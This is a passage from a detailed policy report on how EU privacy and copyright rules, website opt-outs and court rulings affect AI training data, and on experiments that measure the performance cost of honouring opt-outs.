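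The Cross-Border Data Forum calls the pause a success for the Irish commission and says the final conditions bore "little resemblance" to Meta's first proposal. The second claim seems too strong. The safeguards improved, but the central arrangement was still that Meta would train on public posts without asking, and people who objected would have to fill in a form.

### What Meta released while it waited

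Meta continued to release models throughout the pause.

| Date | European posts | Meta's models |
|---|---|---|
| 14 June 2024 | Meta postpones training | |
| 23 July 2024 | | Llama 3.1, with up to 405 billion parameters |
| 4 September 2024 | Irish commission requests an opinion | |
| 25 September 2024 | | Llama 3.2, including versions that handle images |
| 6 December 2024 | | Llama 3.3 |
| 17 December 2024 | European board adopts its opinion | |
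| 5 April 2025 | | Llama 4 |
| 14 April 2025 | Meta announces a new start date | |
| 27 May 2025 | Training on the posts begins | |

Llama 3.1, Meta's most capable model at the time, came out less than four weeks after training on European posts was due to begin, too soon for those posts to have contributed much. Llama 3.2 and 3.3 built on Llama 3.1. The pause could, however, have affected Llama 4, which Meta says was trained partly on public Facebook and Instagram posts. Meta released Llama 4 seven weeks before the company could use European posts for training.

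Llama 4 disappointed many developers, but more European text probably would not have helped much, because Meta had the same kind of text from its users in the rest of the world, along with the public web. Meta argued in Cologne that it needed European users' posts mainly to adapt its AI to regional customs. A model trained without them might know less about Bavarian festivals or Portuguese slang, which would matter to European customers but would hardly weaken its mathematics or programming.

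The pause delayed the launch of Meta's AI assistant in Europe by about nine months. In June 2024 Meta said it could not launch the assistant there for the time being, because without local data it could offer only a second-rate service. It then launched the assistant in March 2025, two months before training on the posts began, so the data cannot have been as indispensable as Meta had suggested.

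Meta evidently didn't need Europeans' posts. The same regulator won a stricter result against X, formerly Twitter, with equally little effect on frontier AI development. In August 2024 the Irish commission asked the Irish High Court to stop X from using Europeans' public posts to train Grok, its sister company xAI's chatbot. X agreed to suspend the use permanently, according to Cross-Border Data Forum, and the case ended in September. xAI released a much stronger model, Grok 3, in February 2025.

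### Why legitimate interest weakens the lever

The Cologne judges decided the case after the quick review usual for an injunction. According to heise online's *Urgent decision*, they found that Meta had a legitimate purpose and no equally effective way to achieve it that was less intrusive for users. They had no doubt that training required large amounts of data, and nobody could reliably anonymize all of it. Meta had also told users about its plans the year before and given them a chance to object, and the judges concluded that its interests outweighed those of its users.

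This reasoning is a problem for anyone who hopes to slow AI with privacy law. Critics object most to the vast quantity of personal data used in training, yet that quantity counted in Meta's favour in the court's test of necessity. If a model needs enormous amounts of text, and nobody can remove all the personal data from that much text, then using some personal data is unavoidable and therefore necessary. The developer of a bigger model, trained on more text, could make the same argument more easily.

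Developers who rely on legitimate interest also avoid the long wait for people to answer consent requests that an opt-in rule would impose. They need a written assessment, a public notice and a working objection form, which don't take long to produce and require about the same work however many people are affected.

Much of Meta's delay also came from going first. The European board needed 104 days to answer questions that no regulator had settled for the whole EU, and other developers can now use the answers. LinkedIn appears to have benefited. In March 2025 it told Ireland's Data Protection Commission that it intended to train on European members' data from early November, according to the commission's *DPC statement on LinkedIn AI Training* (2025). The commission identified risks and recommended changes, as it had with Meta, but LinkedIn kept to its schedule. LinkedIn may have allowed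 time for the review when it chose the date, but it did not have to stop while regulators worked out the law.

Opponents still have some legal arguments. The Cologne ruling is final only for the injunction, so the parties can still bring a full case. The EU's highest court has not decided whether legitimate interest covers AI training, and the Cologne judges could not ask it for guidance in urgent proceedings. The consumer group also relied on a separate GDPR rule that forbids using sensitive data, such as information about health, religion or political opinions, unless one of a short list of exceptions applies. Legitimate interest is not one of them. Posts and web pages contain so much of this information that a strict reading of the rule could make large-scale training on them close to impossible without consent. The Cologne court did not read the rule that strictly, but a higher court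 might.

A regulator can still exclude a company that does not cooperate. The Garante has banned the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek from Italy, and the ban was still in force in March 2026. But DeepSeek trains its models in China, so it loses Italian users but can continue its research.

### The Digital Omnibus

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed to settle most of these questions in developers' favour. Its Digital Omnibus package would amend the GDPR and several other digital laws (Zampone, 2025). It would add an article stating that companies may rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI, unless another law specifically requires consent. Companies would still have to weigh people's interests against their own, limit the data they use and explain what they are doing. They would also have to honour every objection, whereas they can now refuse one if they have compelling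 reasons.

The new article would change little for ordinary personal data, since the European board and the Cologne court had already accepted legitimate interest as a legal basis for training. It would mainly make that position harder to reverse, because a judge who thought training needed consent could no longer say that the legislature had left the question open.

The clause on sensitive data would change more, by creating an exception for sensitive information that remains in a training set despite the developer's efforts to avoid collecting it. A developer that found such information would have to remove it, unless removal took disproportionate effort. In that case, the developer could keep the information if it prevented it from appearing in the model's output or reaching anyone else. Retraining a large model to remove a few people's medical details would presumably count as disproportionate.

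The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, must both adopt the proposal before it can take effect, and either can change it first. Privacy groups, including noyb, oppose the AI clauses. As the Commission proposed them, the clauses would still let opponents challenge a developer's safeguards or its handling of objections, but would remove their best argument for stopping the training altogether.

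## Europe's right to opt out of AI training

European copyright law is also opt-out, so a developer may copy web pages for training unless the owner of the text has refused in a form that software can read. In five EU countries, only 0.7% to 3.8% of websites refuse, but refusals are much more common among the large sites that supply the most text. Often the company that runs the web shop made the choice, rather than the site's owner.

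### From the directive to the AI Act

The text and data mining exception in Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive is open to companies as well as universities. It applies only if the developer has lawful access to the work and the owner has not reserved the right to mine it. A reservation must be express and made "in an appropriate manner". For online works, the directive gives the example of "machine-readable means", which a crawler can recognise without a person reading the page. If the owner has reserved the right, the developer must get a licence or leave the work out.

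The directive does not specify which file or tag counts as an opt-out. In *Who sets the consent signal?*, Lawenda (2026) compares the laws of five member states and finds different wording in each. Germany recognises an online refusal only if it is machine-readable, Poland also requires metadata, and Slovakia does not require any particular form. In practice, nearly all owners who refuse do so in robots.txt. Some tell an AI company's crawler, such as OpenAI's GPTBot, to stay off the whole site. Others use a Content Signal, a line that refuses AI training regardless of which crawler visits. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, introduced these signals in 2025.

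Before the AI Act, if a developer ignored a copyright owner's opt-out, the owner could do little except sue. Article 53 of the Act requires companies that offer a general-purpose model in the EU to identify and respect these opt-outs, and to publish a summary of the content they used for training. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can evaluate a model, restrict its sale in the EU, and fine the company up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Like Italy's ban on ChatGPT, a sales restriction would leave the developer free to continue training.

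Independent experts also wrote a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. Companies that sign its copyright chapter promise to use crawlers that follow robots.txt. Signing does not by itself mean a company complies with copyright law, however, and owners may still opt out by other appropriate means. In December 2025 the Commission opened a consultation on which opt-out formats developers should have to recognise, but by October 2026 it had published no list. A cautious developer might respond to the uncertainty by dropping more text than the law requires, but developers have more incentive to keep any text whose opt-out looks doubtful, because they get the text at once and face a dispute years later, if ever.

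### How much text owners have withheld

The historical baseline is an April 2024 count from *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024), which examined the websites behind three public training datasets derived from Common Crawl (C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma). It compared the sites that had supplied the most text with a random sample, and used archived pages to trace each site's rules back to 2016.

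| | Top 100 sites | Top 500 | Top 2,000 | Random sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| robots.txt closes the site to at least one AI-related crawler | 38.4% | 35.0% | 26.5% | 3.4% |
| Terms of use restrict crawling or AI | 64.1% | 61.0% | 51.2% | 15.7% |
| Paywall | 31.8% | 31.3% | 24.6% | 1.6% |

Half of the top 2,000 are news sites or periodicals, which depend on advertising and subscriptions and so have a reason to object. The random sample is mostly blogs and the websites of organisations and individuals.

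Refusals rose quickly after OpenAI and Google introduced separate names in 2023 that sites could use to keep their text out of training. By April 2024, sites that blocked at least one AI-related crawler accounted for 5% to 7% of the text in each dataset, up from about 1% in mid-2023. Among the largest sources, their share rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33% in a year.

Few sites refused every crawler, though. In C4's largest sources, the sites that refused OpenAI held 25.9% of the text, while those that refused Meta held only 4.1%. A little-known developer therefore loses much less text than a famous one if it has to obey only the rules that name it. The crawls behind all three datasets had also ended by June 2023, before most of the refusals appeared, and C4's dates from April 2019. The refusals could not retrieve those copies, so opting out protects new text far better than text that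 had already been collected. Longpre and colleagues measured how much text a developer would give up if it crawled the same sites again and obeyed every refusal.

If robots.txt refusals had removed 7% of the Olmo team's pool of 9.3 trillion tokens, about 8.6 trillion would have remained, though the team would have lost a larger share of its best sources. Terms of use that restrict crawling or AI cover far more text, between 43% and 53% of each dataset. If the team had obeyed those as well, it would have had about 4.7 trillion tokens left, less than the 5.9 trillion in its final mix. The 4.7 trillion figure is rough, because the margin of error for RefinedWeb is 30 percentage points either way. Even so, the legal status of websites' terms probably affects the supply of text more than the number of owners who edit robots.txt.

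A newer and much larger count covers ordinary websites. In October 2026 Lawenda crawled all the Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German domains on lists drawn from Common Crawl, and reached 3,445,751 sites. Of these, 45,837 (1.3%) refused AI training. Germany had the lowest rate at 0.70% and the Czech Republic the highest at 3.82%.

These lists miss some of the firmest refusals, because a site that blocks Common Crawl's crawler rarely appears on them. Lawenda could measure the gap in Slovakia, where the registry publishes every domain. In a random sample from the registry, 4.3% of sites refused, compared with 2.9% on the Slovak list. Popular sites refused 3.6 to 13 times as often as unranked ones, depending on the country. Of the 131 German sites among the world's 10,000 most popular, 41 refused.

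The low overall rates do not mean that the trend of 2023 and 2024 has reversed, because Lawenda counted sites, most of them small, while Longpre and colleagues counted text, much of which comes from large sites.

### Who chooses the default

Shoptet, a company that hosts web shops in the Czech Republic and Slovakia, writes the robots.txt file for its customers. Between August and September 2026 it added a line that allows search engines but refuses AI training. Shop owners can change the setting. By October about 60% of Czech Shoptet shops carried the refusal, and about 1% carried a line permitting every use. Shoptet's refusal line accounted for 78% of the Czech refusals that Lawenda found. Without it the Czech refusal rate would fall from 3.82% to 0.84%, close to Germany's.

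Other companies leave their customers' sites open unless the owner acts, and hardly any owners do.

| Company | Setting if the owner does nothing | Share of its sites with the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| IdoSell (Polish web shops) | Refuses AI crawlers | 95.2% |
| Shoptet (Czech web shops) | Refuses AI training | 60.3% |
| Cloudflare (optional robots.txt service) | No refusal | 0.32% to 2.09% |
| Squarespace (website builder) | No refusal | 0.19% |

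Differences in what site owners want can hardly explain a gap this wide, though a shop may want different things from a photographer with a Squarespace portfolio. IdoSell's shops are also the closest thing to a small trial of an opt-in rule, because a merchant has to switch a setting to "yes" before robots.txt allows AI crawlers. At most one shop in twenty had done so. Under an opt-in law, developers might similarly lose most web text.

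This gives people who want to slow AI development a reason to focus on platform companies. A campaign aimed at owners has to persuade them one at a time, whereas Shoptet closed thousands of shops to training in a single update. But the text it withheld is presumably mostly product descriptions, which developers can easily do without. Platforms also have their own interests. Their customers want people to find them, which is probably why Shoptet's default still allows crawling for search. Cloudflare has asked new customers since July 2025 whether to block AI crawlers, and it used the phrase "a new business model" in its announcement, which suggests it expects crawler operators to pay. A frontier developer could pay for access, and doing so would not delay it much.

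A platform's default refusal may not count in law. The directive requires the rightholder to reserve the right expressly, and it isn't clear that a shopkeeper who has never seen the setting has done so. Lawenda considers the question open. If courts rejected such defaults, between 15% and 78% of the refusals on the five national lists would lapse.

Meta, at least, seems comfortable with the present rule. It funded Biga's (2026) policy brief in *The Battle for Data*, which supports the opt-out because it lets AI companies operate "without major barriers to data access", such as having to license every item. Biga also argues that no rule can give developers easier access without leaving owners with less. The funding is a reason to distrust the brief's advice to legislators, but it makes the brief better evidence on whether the rule delays developers, because a developer probably wouldn't pay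 to defend a rule that was slowing it down.

### Whether crawlers obey

Refusals work only if crawlers respect them. Common Crawl's crawler evidently does. In the Slovak registry sample, 2.75% of the sites missing from Common Crawl's list block that crawler, compared with 0.35% of the sites on the list, as one would expect if the crawler obeys refusals. Other crawlers are less reliable. Lawenda cites a 2025 study by Kim, Bock and colleagues titled *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*. According to Longpre and colleagues, most crawlers ignore terms of use, which are written for people.

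Longpre and colleagues also report accusations, which they could not confirm, that several AI developers had bypassed publishers' robots.txt files. The accusations may have arisen because companies treat crawling for training differently from fetching a page to answer a user's question. OpenAI uses GPTBot for training and a crawler with another name for answering users, so a site that blocks only GPTBot can still receive visits from OpenAI.

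Owners also make mistakes that let in even crawlers that comply with refusals. In the 2024 audit, 4.5% of sites refused crawlers called "anthropic-ai" or "claude-web", names that Anthropic does not recognise, but not its real crawler, ClaudeBot. Lists of names are also often incomplete. Among the sites in Lawenda's study that refuse by naming crawlers, 20% to 42% name those of a single company, and only 18% to 53% block Common Crawl's. A page closed to GPTBot can still end up in Common Crawl's archive, and OpenAI or anyone else can download it from there. Article 53 presumably obliges a developer to check for the refusal anyway, but outsiders can't easily tell whether the developer did.

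The largest developers have offered to make opting out simpler. On 30 October 2026, OpenAI promised in *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* to honour a new section of robots.txt that covers AI training in general, so that website owners need not list every crawler. Rijo (2026) reported in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* that Google, Microsoft and Anthropic support the same signal. Honouring the signal is voluntary, and OpenAI gave no date beyond "the coming months".

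Sasson (2026) reports in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out* that existing files will not count as a refusal under the new scheme, even if they disallow all crawlers. Owners have to add the new section. Rijo adds that Microsoft will stop treating two older tags as refusals on 1 March 2027, so owners who rely on those tags and miss the news will again be permitting training. Permission therefore remains the default, although a platform that added the section for all its customers could withhold their text from four major developers at once.

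### What the courts would require of developers

European courts have tended to accept that Article 4 can cover AI training, but have disagreed about its conditions. Two rulings from 2024 concern robots.txt, though neither was about training a model. The Budapest Court of Appeal treated the file as a machine-readable objection in a dispute over a search engine. In a case about a news monitoring service, the District Court of Amsterdam found that a file excluding only certain AI crawlers was not a sufficient objection. Under the Dutch court's approach, a developer would have to honour a general refusal but could presumably ignore a list of other companies' crawlers.

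*Kneschke v. LAION* may settle whether a refusal written in ordinary language is valid. Robert Kneschke, a stock photographer, sued LAION, the non-profit behind the LAION-5B image dataset, and lost in two Hamburg courts. The lower court remarked in 2024 that such a refusal might be valid because software might be able to read it. In December 2025 the appeal court called this question disputed and described the legal requirement as open to any technology. It also treated an image agency's refusal as Kneschke's own, because the agency held a licence from him. That might help a platform that refuses on its customers' behalf, but only if it has a similar contract with them.

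Germany's Federal Court of Justice heard the case on 3 September 2026 (dpa-AFX, *Streit um KI-Datensatz*, 2026) and is due to rule on 17 December (Zeitgeistish, *Fotos für KI-Training*, 2026). If the court accepts opt-outs written in ordinary language, developers will have to collect and interpret the terms of every site they copy. A language model could do most of this, and the Olmo team's screening of 156 million PDFs suggests that developers could afford it.

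How much text they would then have to leave out depends on what wording counts as an opt-out. Lawenda found express refusals of data mining or AI training in the terms of at most 0.092% of sites, so a ruling limited to those would barely change the supply of text. The terms that cover about half the text in the 2024 audit include general bans on crawling. If such bans also counted as opt-outs, the rule would come much closer to creating the scarcity that campaigners for delay want.

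In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, the music rights organisation GEMA complained that OpenAI's models had memorised song lyrics and reproduced them without permission. On 11 November 2025 the Regional Court of Munich ruled that the models had unlawfully used lyrics by nine German authors (Aera, *AI Training Meets Copyright Law*, 2026). According to Open Future, a think tank, the court accepted that Article 4 can apply to training but said almost nothing about how copyright owners should opt out.

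The ruling would require a developer to license such lyrics or prevent the model from memorising them. Developers already remove duplicates before training, which helps prevent memorisation. Open Future objects that some of GEMA's evidence was weak, since many teenagers can also repeat a fifteen-word fragment, and wants courts to ignore such trivial copying. Without such a threshold, a developer could never be sure that a model was free of protected text. But the remedy concerns particular works, and a developer can deal with those and still train on the rest of the web.

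The EU's highest court has yet to decide its first case on generative AI, *Like Company v. Google*. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, says that Google trained its Gemini models on articles from the publisher's news sites and reproduced them in the chatbot's answers. Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General who advises the court, delivered his opinion on 3 November 2026. He thought the court should not answer the questions about training, because nothing showed that Google had trained on these articles and training is not an "online use" of a press publication. According to a press release from the Court of Justice of the EU, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he added that Article 4 generally permits training. The opinion does not bind the judges, and Szpunar describes some of his views on the questions he considered hypothetical as provisional (*Opinion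 of Advocate General Szpunar*, 2026).

A careful developer could meet the conditions he would set for training. According to Cornelißen's summary in *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026), a developer must avoid obviously illegal sources such as pirate libraries, must not break technical protections, and must honour refusals in robots.txt. Terms of use could also count as refusals if current crawlers can reliably interpret them. The duty would therefore grow as language models improve, since a legal notice that no crawler could interpret in 2019 may be easy to interpret now.

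Szpunar would be stricter about a chatbot's answers. Google could infringe a publisher's rights if Gemini got past a paywall to fetch an article, or if its answer followed the article's wording so closely that nobody needed to read the original. Google could comply by respecting paywalls and having Gemini restate the facts in new words. The people who run the chatbot would make these changes, which would not delay the training of the next model.

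Most owners would lack evidence, as Like Company did. Szpunar's answer is the summary of training data that the AI Act requires. An owner might learn from the summary that a developer had used its site, but would still have to show that its refusal was valid and in place when the developer copied the site.

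## Models trained without the withheld text

A developer that honoured every opt-out would have less text to train on, but its models would not necessarily be worse. Three research projects have trained models under this kind of restriction. Two of them, which share several researchers, excluded sites that had opted out by January 2025, and neither shows a clear loss of general ability. The third used only text that is out of copyright or openly licensed. Its models performed about as well as older models of the same size, but worse than models trained on the best selections of web text.

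### Two ways to measure the gap

The data compliance gap is the difference in performance between a model trained on all available web text and one trained only on text from sites that have not opted out. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues introduced the term and made the first measurements in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025). The two models must differ only in their training text, since otherwise something else could cause the gap.

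The team started with FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of educational pages from Common Crawl. Because Common Crawl's archive keeps pages whose owners later blocked crawling, the team checked each site's robots.txt as of January 2025 and dropped the sites that blocked AI crawlers, including crawlers run by OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. This removed 8% of the tokens. The sites that lost the most pages mainly covered news, science and technology, and health.

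To measure exactly how much withholding text affects performance, researchers trained two models from scratch, one with the withheld text and one without it. Each had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 100 billion tokens. On ten standard tests of general knowledge and common sense, the model trained with the withheld text averaged 42.5 and the model trained without it averaged 42.8.

The lead of the model trained without the withheld text comes entirely from WinoGrande, a test with two possible answers to each question, on which guessing scores about 50. That model scored 57.5, compared with 52.2 for the model trained with the text. On the other nine tests, the model trained with the text was ahead by an average of 0.3 points. Both differences are probably noise, so they don't show that obeying opt-outs improves a model. Some tests were also too hard for such small models to reveal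 any harm from leaving the text out. On CommonsenseQA, which has five options, both models scored between 20 and 21, about the same as guessing.

Both models trained on the same number of tokens, a small part of what remained after filtering. The experiment therefore measures the effect of losing particular sites, not of running short of text.

The second method is an approximation that saves computing by running the long first part of training only once. The team trained one model on filtered text and copied it near the end of training. One copy finished on filtered text alone, while the others finished on filtered text with some of the withheld pages put back. The team did this with 10 billion of 100 billion tokens remaining, and again with 100 billion of 1.7 trillion remaining. The withheld pages came from news, medical, and maths and science sites among the 50 that had lost the most pages.

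Only the medical pages made a consistent difference, and mainly in the longer run.

| Withheld text put back | PubMedQA, after 100 billion tokens | PubMedQA, after 1.7 trillion | Health and science facts, after 1.7 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.4 | 61.4 | 44.5 |
| News | 57.2 | 61.2 | 44.7 |
| Medical | 57.0 | 63.0 | 46.9 |
| Maths and science | 56.6 | 61.6 | 45.6 |

PubMedQA is a test based on biomedical research papers. The other two kinds of text changed the score by only 0.2 points in the longer run, so a rise of 1.6 points looks real, though small.

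The medical sites also supplied far more text than the others, about 10 billion tokens compared with about 1 billion for news and 1.4 billion for maths and science. The team put each kind back in its natural proportion to a pool of 4.5 trillion tokens, which works out to about 0.2 billion tokens of withheld medical text in the last 100 billion, and a tenth as much news. Even that little medical text raised the score. The result for news proves little, because hardly any news was added.

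A developer could replace some of the medical text without breaking any rule. One of the nine medical sites belongs to BioMed Central, which publishes its papers under open licences. PubMed Central, a US government archive, distributes openly licensed papers in bulk.

### Why losing the news made so little difference

In a stronger test of the effect of news, the team removed 1,158 news publishers from the filtered text, whether or not they had opted out. This removed another 4% of the tokens. A model trained from scratch on the remaining text averaged 42.6, and its scores did not fall even on questions about political claims or facts that change over time, where newspapers should help most.

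One explanation is that opting out removes a website but not every copy of its articles, because a publisher does not control the robots.txt files of other sites. Fan and colleagues looked for documents that shared a run of 50 words with a page from *The New York Times*. These made up 0.354% of the full collection and 0.267% of the filtered one, so they were still about three quarters as common after the newspaper's own site was removed. For example, a website that had not refused crawlers had republished a *Times* report on a quantum computing laboratory.

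Some of these matches are not leaks. The news site Medical Xpress blocks crawlers but often reprints other organisations' press releases, including one from Stanford about a blood test for chronic fatigue syndrome, and other sites carry the same releases. Most matches with the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange were quotations from elsewhere, including lines from Poe's "The Raven". The counts therefore overstate how much of the owners' own writing survived the filter.

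The facts in an article also appear in other sources, so a model might learn them without seeing the article. To test this, Fan and colleagues wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on *Times* articles. After 100 billion tokens, the model trained with the withheld text answered 28.9% correctly and the model trained without it 27.5%. Guessing would score 25%. The researchers interpret the gap as a loss of specific knowledge, but a difference of 1.4 points on 1,000 questions could easily be chance. Longer training on permitted text more than made up for the missing articles, raising the score to 30.2% after 1.7 trillion tokens. Putting withheld news back near the end gave 30.1%.

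Such substitutes may be scarcer in languages with less text online. *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (2024), a Norwegian study, found that adding newspapers raised a model's average performance by 6.37% over the base model. Adding nonfiction books as well brought the gain to 6.52%, while adding only fiction lowered performance by 1.40%. If all Norwegian publishers refused to let models train on their text, models would probably get worse at Norwegian. That would be a loss for Norwegians but would do little to slow the development of models trained mostly on English.

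Fan and colleagues did find one weakness in English models that may be connected with news. On a separate set of factual questions, the model trained without the withheld text was worse at recognising statements that had been altered to make them false. It was also worse at facts from tables and lists. They suggest that newspapers help a model resist falsehoods, and that the second weakness arises because the medical and scientific sites that opt out contain many tables. Neither explanation has been tested, but the first is consistent with which news sites refuse crawlers. Lawenda cites a 2026 study in which 60.0% of reputable news sites refused at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. Opt-outs may therefore make the remaining news less reliable while barely reducing its quantity.

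### Apertus, a large model that honours opt-outs

Two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre used the same approach to build much larger models, called Apertus. They released Apertus in September 2025, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They trained each version on 15 trillion tokens, 150 times as many as Fan and colleagues used for the models they trained from scratch.

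In *Apertus*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) applied opt-outs retroactively. They ranked websites by how much text each had supplied, took the top million in English and the top million in other languages, and fetched their robots.txt files in January 2025. If a site's file disallowed AI crawlers, the team removed its pages from the whole archive, which covered 2013 to 2024. This removed about 8% of the English text and 4% of the rest. The team treated text as usable if they could not get the site's robots.txt file, so owners of sites that had gone offline could no longer opt out.

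The table compares the larger Apertus with other models of its time. OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, is fully open, so its training data is public, unlike that of Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. The first two rows show results for models straight after pretraining, and the last row shows results for the versions adapted to follow instructions.

| Average score | Apertus 70B | OLMo 2 32B | Llama 70B | Qwen2.5 72B |
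|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding language (six tests) | 67.5 | 67.7 | 67.3 | 69.8 |
| Factual knowledge (seven tests) | 58.9 | 62.0 | 66.7 | 72.5 |
| Programming and maths (six tests) | 54.4 | 56.7 | 74.3 | 74.6 |

The Llama scores are for version 3.1 in the first two rows and 3.3 in the last. Apertus matched Llama at understanding language but was well behind on factual knowledge and further behind on programming and maths.

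Opt-outs could explain some of Apertus's shortfall, but so could other differences. Most of the competing models had gone through reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards correct answers, and Apertus had not yet done so. About 40% of its pretraining text was in languages other than English. The team also removed personal details and the most toxic pages, used only permissively licensed program code, and excluded some tokens from the prediction task to stop the model from memorising passages. Nobody trained a second Apertus with the withheld text, so we don't know how much of the shortfall each choice caused.

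The smaller Apertus model used the same filters, yet it scored 56.9 on factual knowledge, compared with 53.2 for Llama 3.1 8B and 58.6 for Qwen2.5 7B. This suggests that the missing sites were not the main problem for the 70-billion-parameter model, unless only large models have the capacity to benefit from those sites. The larger model may instead have been trained with the wrong settings. The team suspected that it had set the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model, too low. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) supports this, reporting that doubling the rate gave better results in continued training of the same model.

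Apertus 1.5 came out on 24 July 2026. The team trained the smaller model on 4 trillion more tokens and the larger one on 2 trillion more, again honouring opt-outs, and added reinforcement learning. Scores improved on nearly every test. An optional mode that lets the model reason before it answers raised the smaller model's maths results by up to 20 points. That model also followed instructions better than every model the team compared it with, including some whose developers do not publish their data. These gains show that a developer can improve a model considerably without the withheld text.

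Still, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that fully open models trail the best models whose training data is unpublished. According to Swissinfo's *has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, the larger Apertus remains well behind models of similar size in programming, maths and reasoning. Federico Magnolfi, whose company builds products with Apertus, told the outlet that version 1.0 was about two years behind the best American models when it was released. Opt-outs can explain only part of that lag, because Apertus also had less money and computing power. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, which adapted the model for Southeast Asian languages, thought giving up some data does affect performance, while a colleague of Magnolfi's expected only a "slight quality gap". These are practitioners' impressions, but they are a good reason not to treat Fan and colleagues' result as proof that the withheld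 text has no value.

### Using only openly licensed text

The Common Pile is a much stricter test, because it leaves out nearly all ordinary web pages. In *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) collected 8 terabytes of text from 30 sources. They accepted only works in the public domain and works whose owners let anyone use, change and share them for any purpose, including commercial ones. The sources include research papers, government documents, court decisions, patents, books published before 1929, Wikipedia, program code and transcripts of 1.1 million YouTube videos.

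Checking licences was much of the work. People often repost others' writing under a licence they have no right to grant, so the team rejected whole collections whose licence labels it did not trust. It searched 52 Common Crawl snapshots for pages with a suitable licence notice, then checked the 1,000 largest sites by hand, because a notice may cover only a photograph on the page. It also excluded text written by AI models, because the law is unsettled on licensing the output of a model trained on unlicensed text.

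The team then trained two 7-billion-parameter models, called Comma, one on 1 trillion tokens and the other on 2 trillion. It compared the first with models of the same size trained on the same number of tokens, including Meta's first Llama. Comma scored highest on more than half of the tests and did especially well on programming and academic knowledge. It did less well on HellaSwag and PIQA, which test common sense about everyday situations. Kandpal and colleagues point out that HellaSwag scores depend heavily on personal blogs and text about hobbies and sports, which the Common Pile mostly lacks.

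These comparisons make the Common Pile look somewhat better than it is, because the competing models dated from 2023 and 2024, and developers had learned a good deal about selecting data and training models by the time the Comma models were trained. The second Comma model also shows how little openly licensed text there is. To reach 2 trillion tokens, the team went through its training mix about twice, using some sources up to 16 times. The model was still competitive with Llama 2 and other models trained on 2 trillion tokens, but Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, trained on 36 trillion, beat it on most tests.

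A fairer comparison trains new models in the same way on different collections. Nezhurina, Raj and colleagues (2025) did this in *open-sci-ref-0.02* with models of up to 1.7 billion parameters. After 300 billion tokens, the largest model averaged 0.50 across eleven tests when trained on the Comma text and 0.47 when trained on Common Corpus, another permissively licensed collection. It averaged 0.57 when trained on FineWeb-Edu, from which opt-outs had not been removed. Comma's strength in academic knowledge also disappeared in the comparison with FineWeb-Edu, whose web pages were chosen for their educational value. On a test of harder school science questions, the Comma model scored 0.36 and the FineWeb-Edu model scored 0.48.

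The differences in performance between models trained on different collections generally widened as the models grew. Some widening is to be expected, because the smallest models do badly whatever they train on. But if the trend continued, experiments on small models would understate what a frontier developer would lose by giving up unlicensed text.

Careful selection can close part of the gap. *MixtureVitae* (2025) combines permissively licensed text with other sources its makers consider legally low-risk, and adds a large amount of synthetic text, mathematics and worked reasoning. In Nezhurina and colleagues' comparison, it averaged 0.56, almost as high as FineWeb-Edu. But most of the improvement came from two tests where practice with questions and instructions helps. On the other nine, it scored 0.59 to FineWeb-Edu's 0.64.

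A later model trained on the Common Pile fits the same pattern. In *Anchored Decoding* (2026), the 1.8-billion-parameter TinyComma did better than similar-sized models with low copyright risk but worse than those the paper classes as risky. The lack of recent books may be one reason. According to *Stacked from One* (2026), models predicted text less well when their further training left out Books3, a collection of copyrighted books that is no longer available online.

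Under an opt-in law, developers could ask owners for permission to use text beyond the Common Pile. The makers of GPT-NL, a Dutch language model, combined permissively licensed text with material that owners licensed specifically to them (*GPT-NL Public Corpus*, 2026). A frontier developer could afford many more such agreements, so the Comma results are closer to a worst case than to a forecast.

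### Larger models and more refusals

No frontier developer has published a comparison of models trained with and without opted-out text. Apertus comes closest, but Imanol Schlag, one of its leaders, said in the supercomputing centre's announcement (CSCS, 2026) that the project "is not about competing with frontier models". The evidence from small models does not show whether leaving out this text would make a larger difference at the frontier.

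Withholding text might hurt larger models more than the small ones Fan and colleagues trained. The team points out that larger models memorise more of their training text, and do so faster, so they could get more out of a medical journal or a newspaper archive. The small models also couldn't be used to test reasoning in maths and science, where withheld text might matter more than it does for recalling facts. On the other hand, the gap on the team's factual questions became less noticeable with longer training, and frontier developers train for much longer than an academic team can. A large model may also need fewer copies of a fact to learn it, so the remaining copies would be more useful.

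The tests are another weakness. Most date from before 2021 and consist of short multiple-choice questions about school science, everyday situations or general knowledge. A model can do well on them and still be poor at writing a large program or carrying out a research project, abilities that matter more to people who worry about advanced AI. The Apertus results include programming and maths, but without a twin model there is no way to tell how much the opt-outs lowered the scores.

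The results also depend on how few sites had refused. Fan and colleagues suspect that many small publishers made up for the large ones that were missing. If so, the first refusals do little harm to a developer's models, and later ones would do more, because the sites that carry copies or alternative accounts of the withheld material would begin to refuse too. Removing 1,158 news publishers was not enough to reach that point, but those publishers held only 4% of the text.

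Work on Apertus 1.5 suggests that excluding sites unless they opt in could remove far more training data than excluding only those that refuse. For MINT-1T, a public collection of web pages with their images, the team excluded sites known to have refused AI crawlers and lost about 2% of the material. Xu and colleagues calculated that keeping only sites in their database of robots.txt files would have removed about 96%. As far as the team knew, most of the sites in that 96% had not refused AI crawlers, but an opt-in rule would exclude them too.

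## How much delay a loss of text would cause

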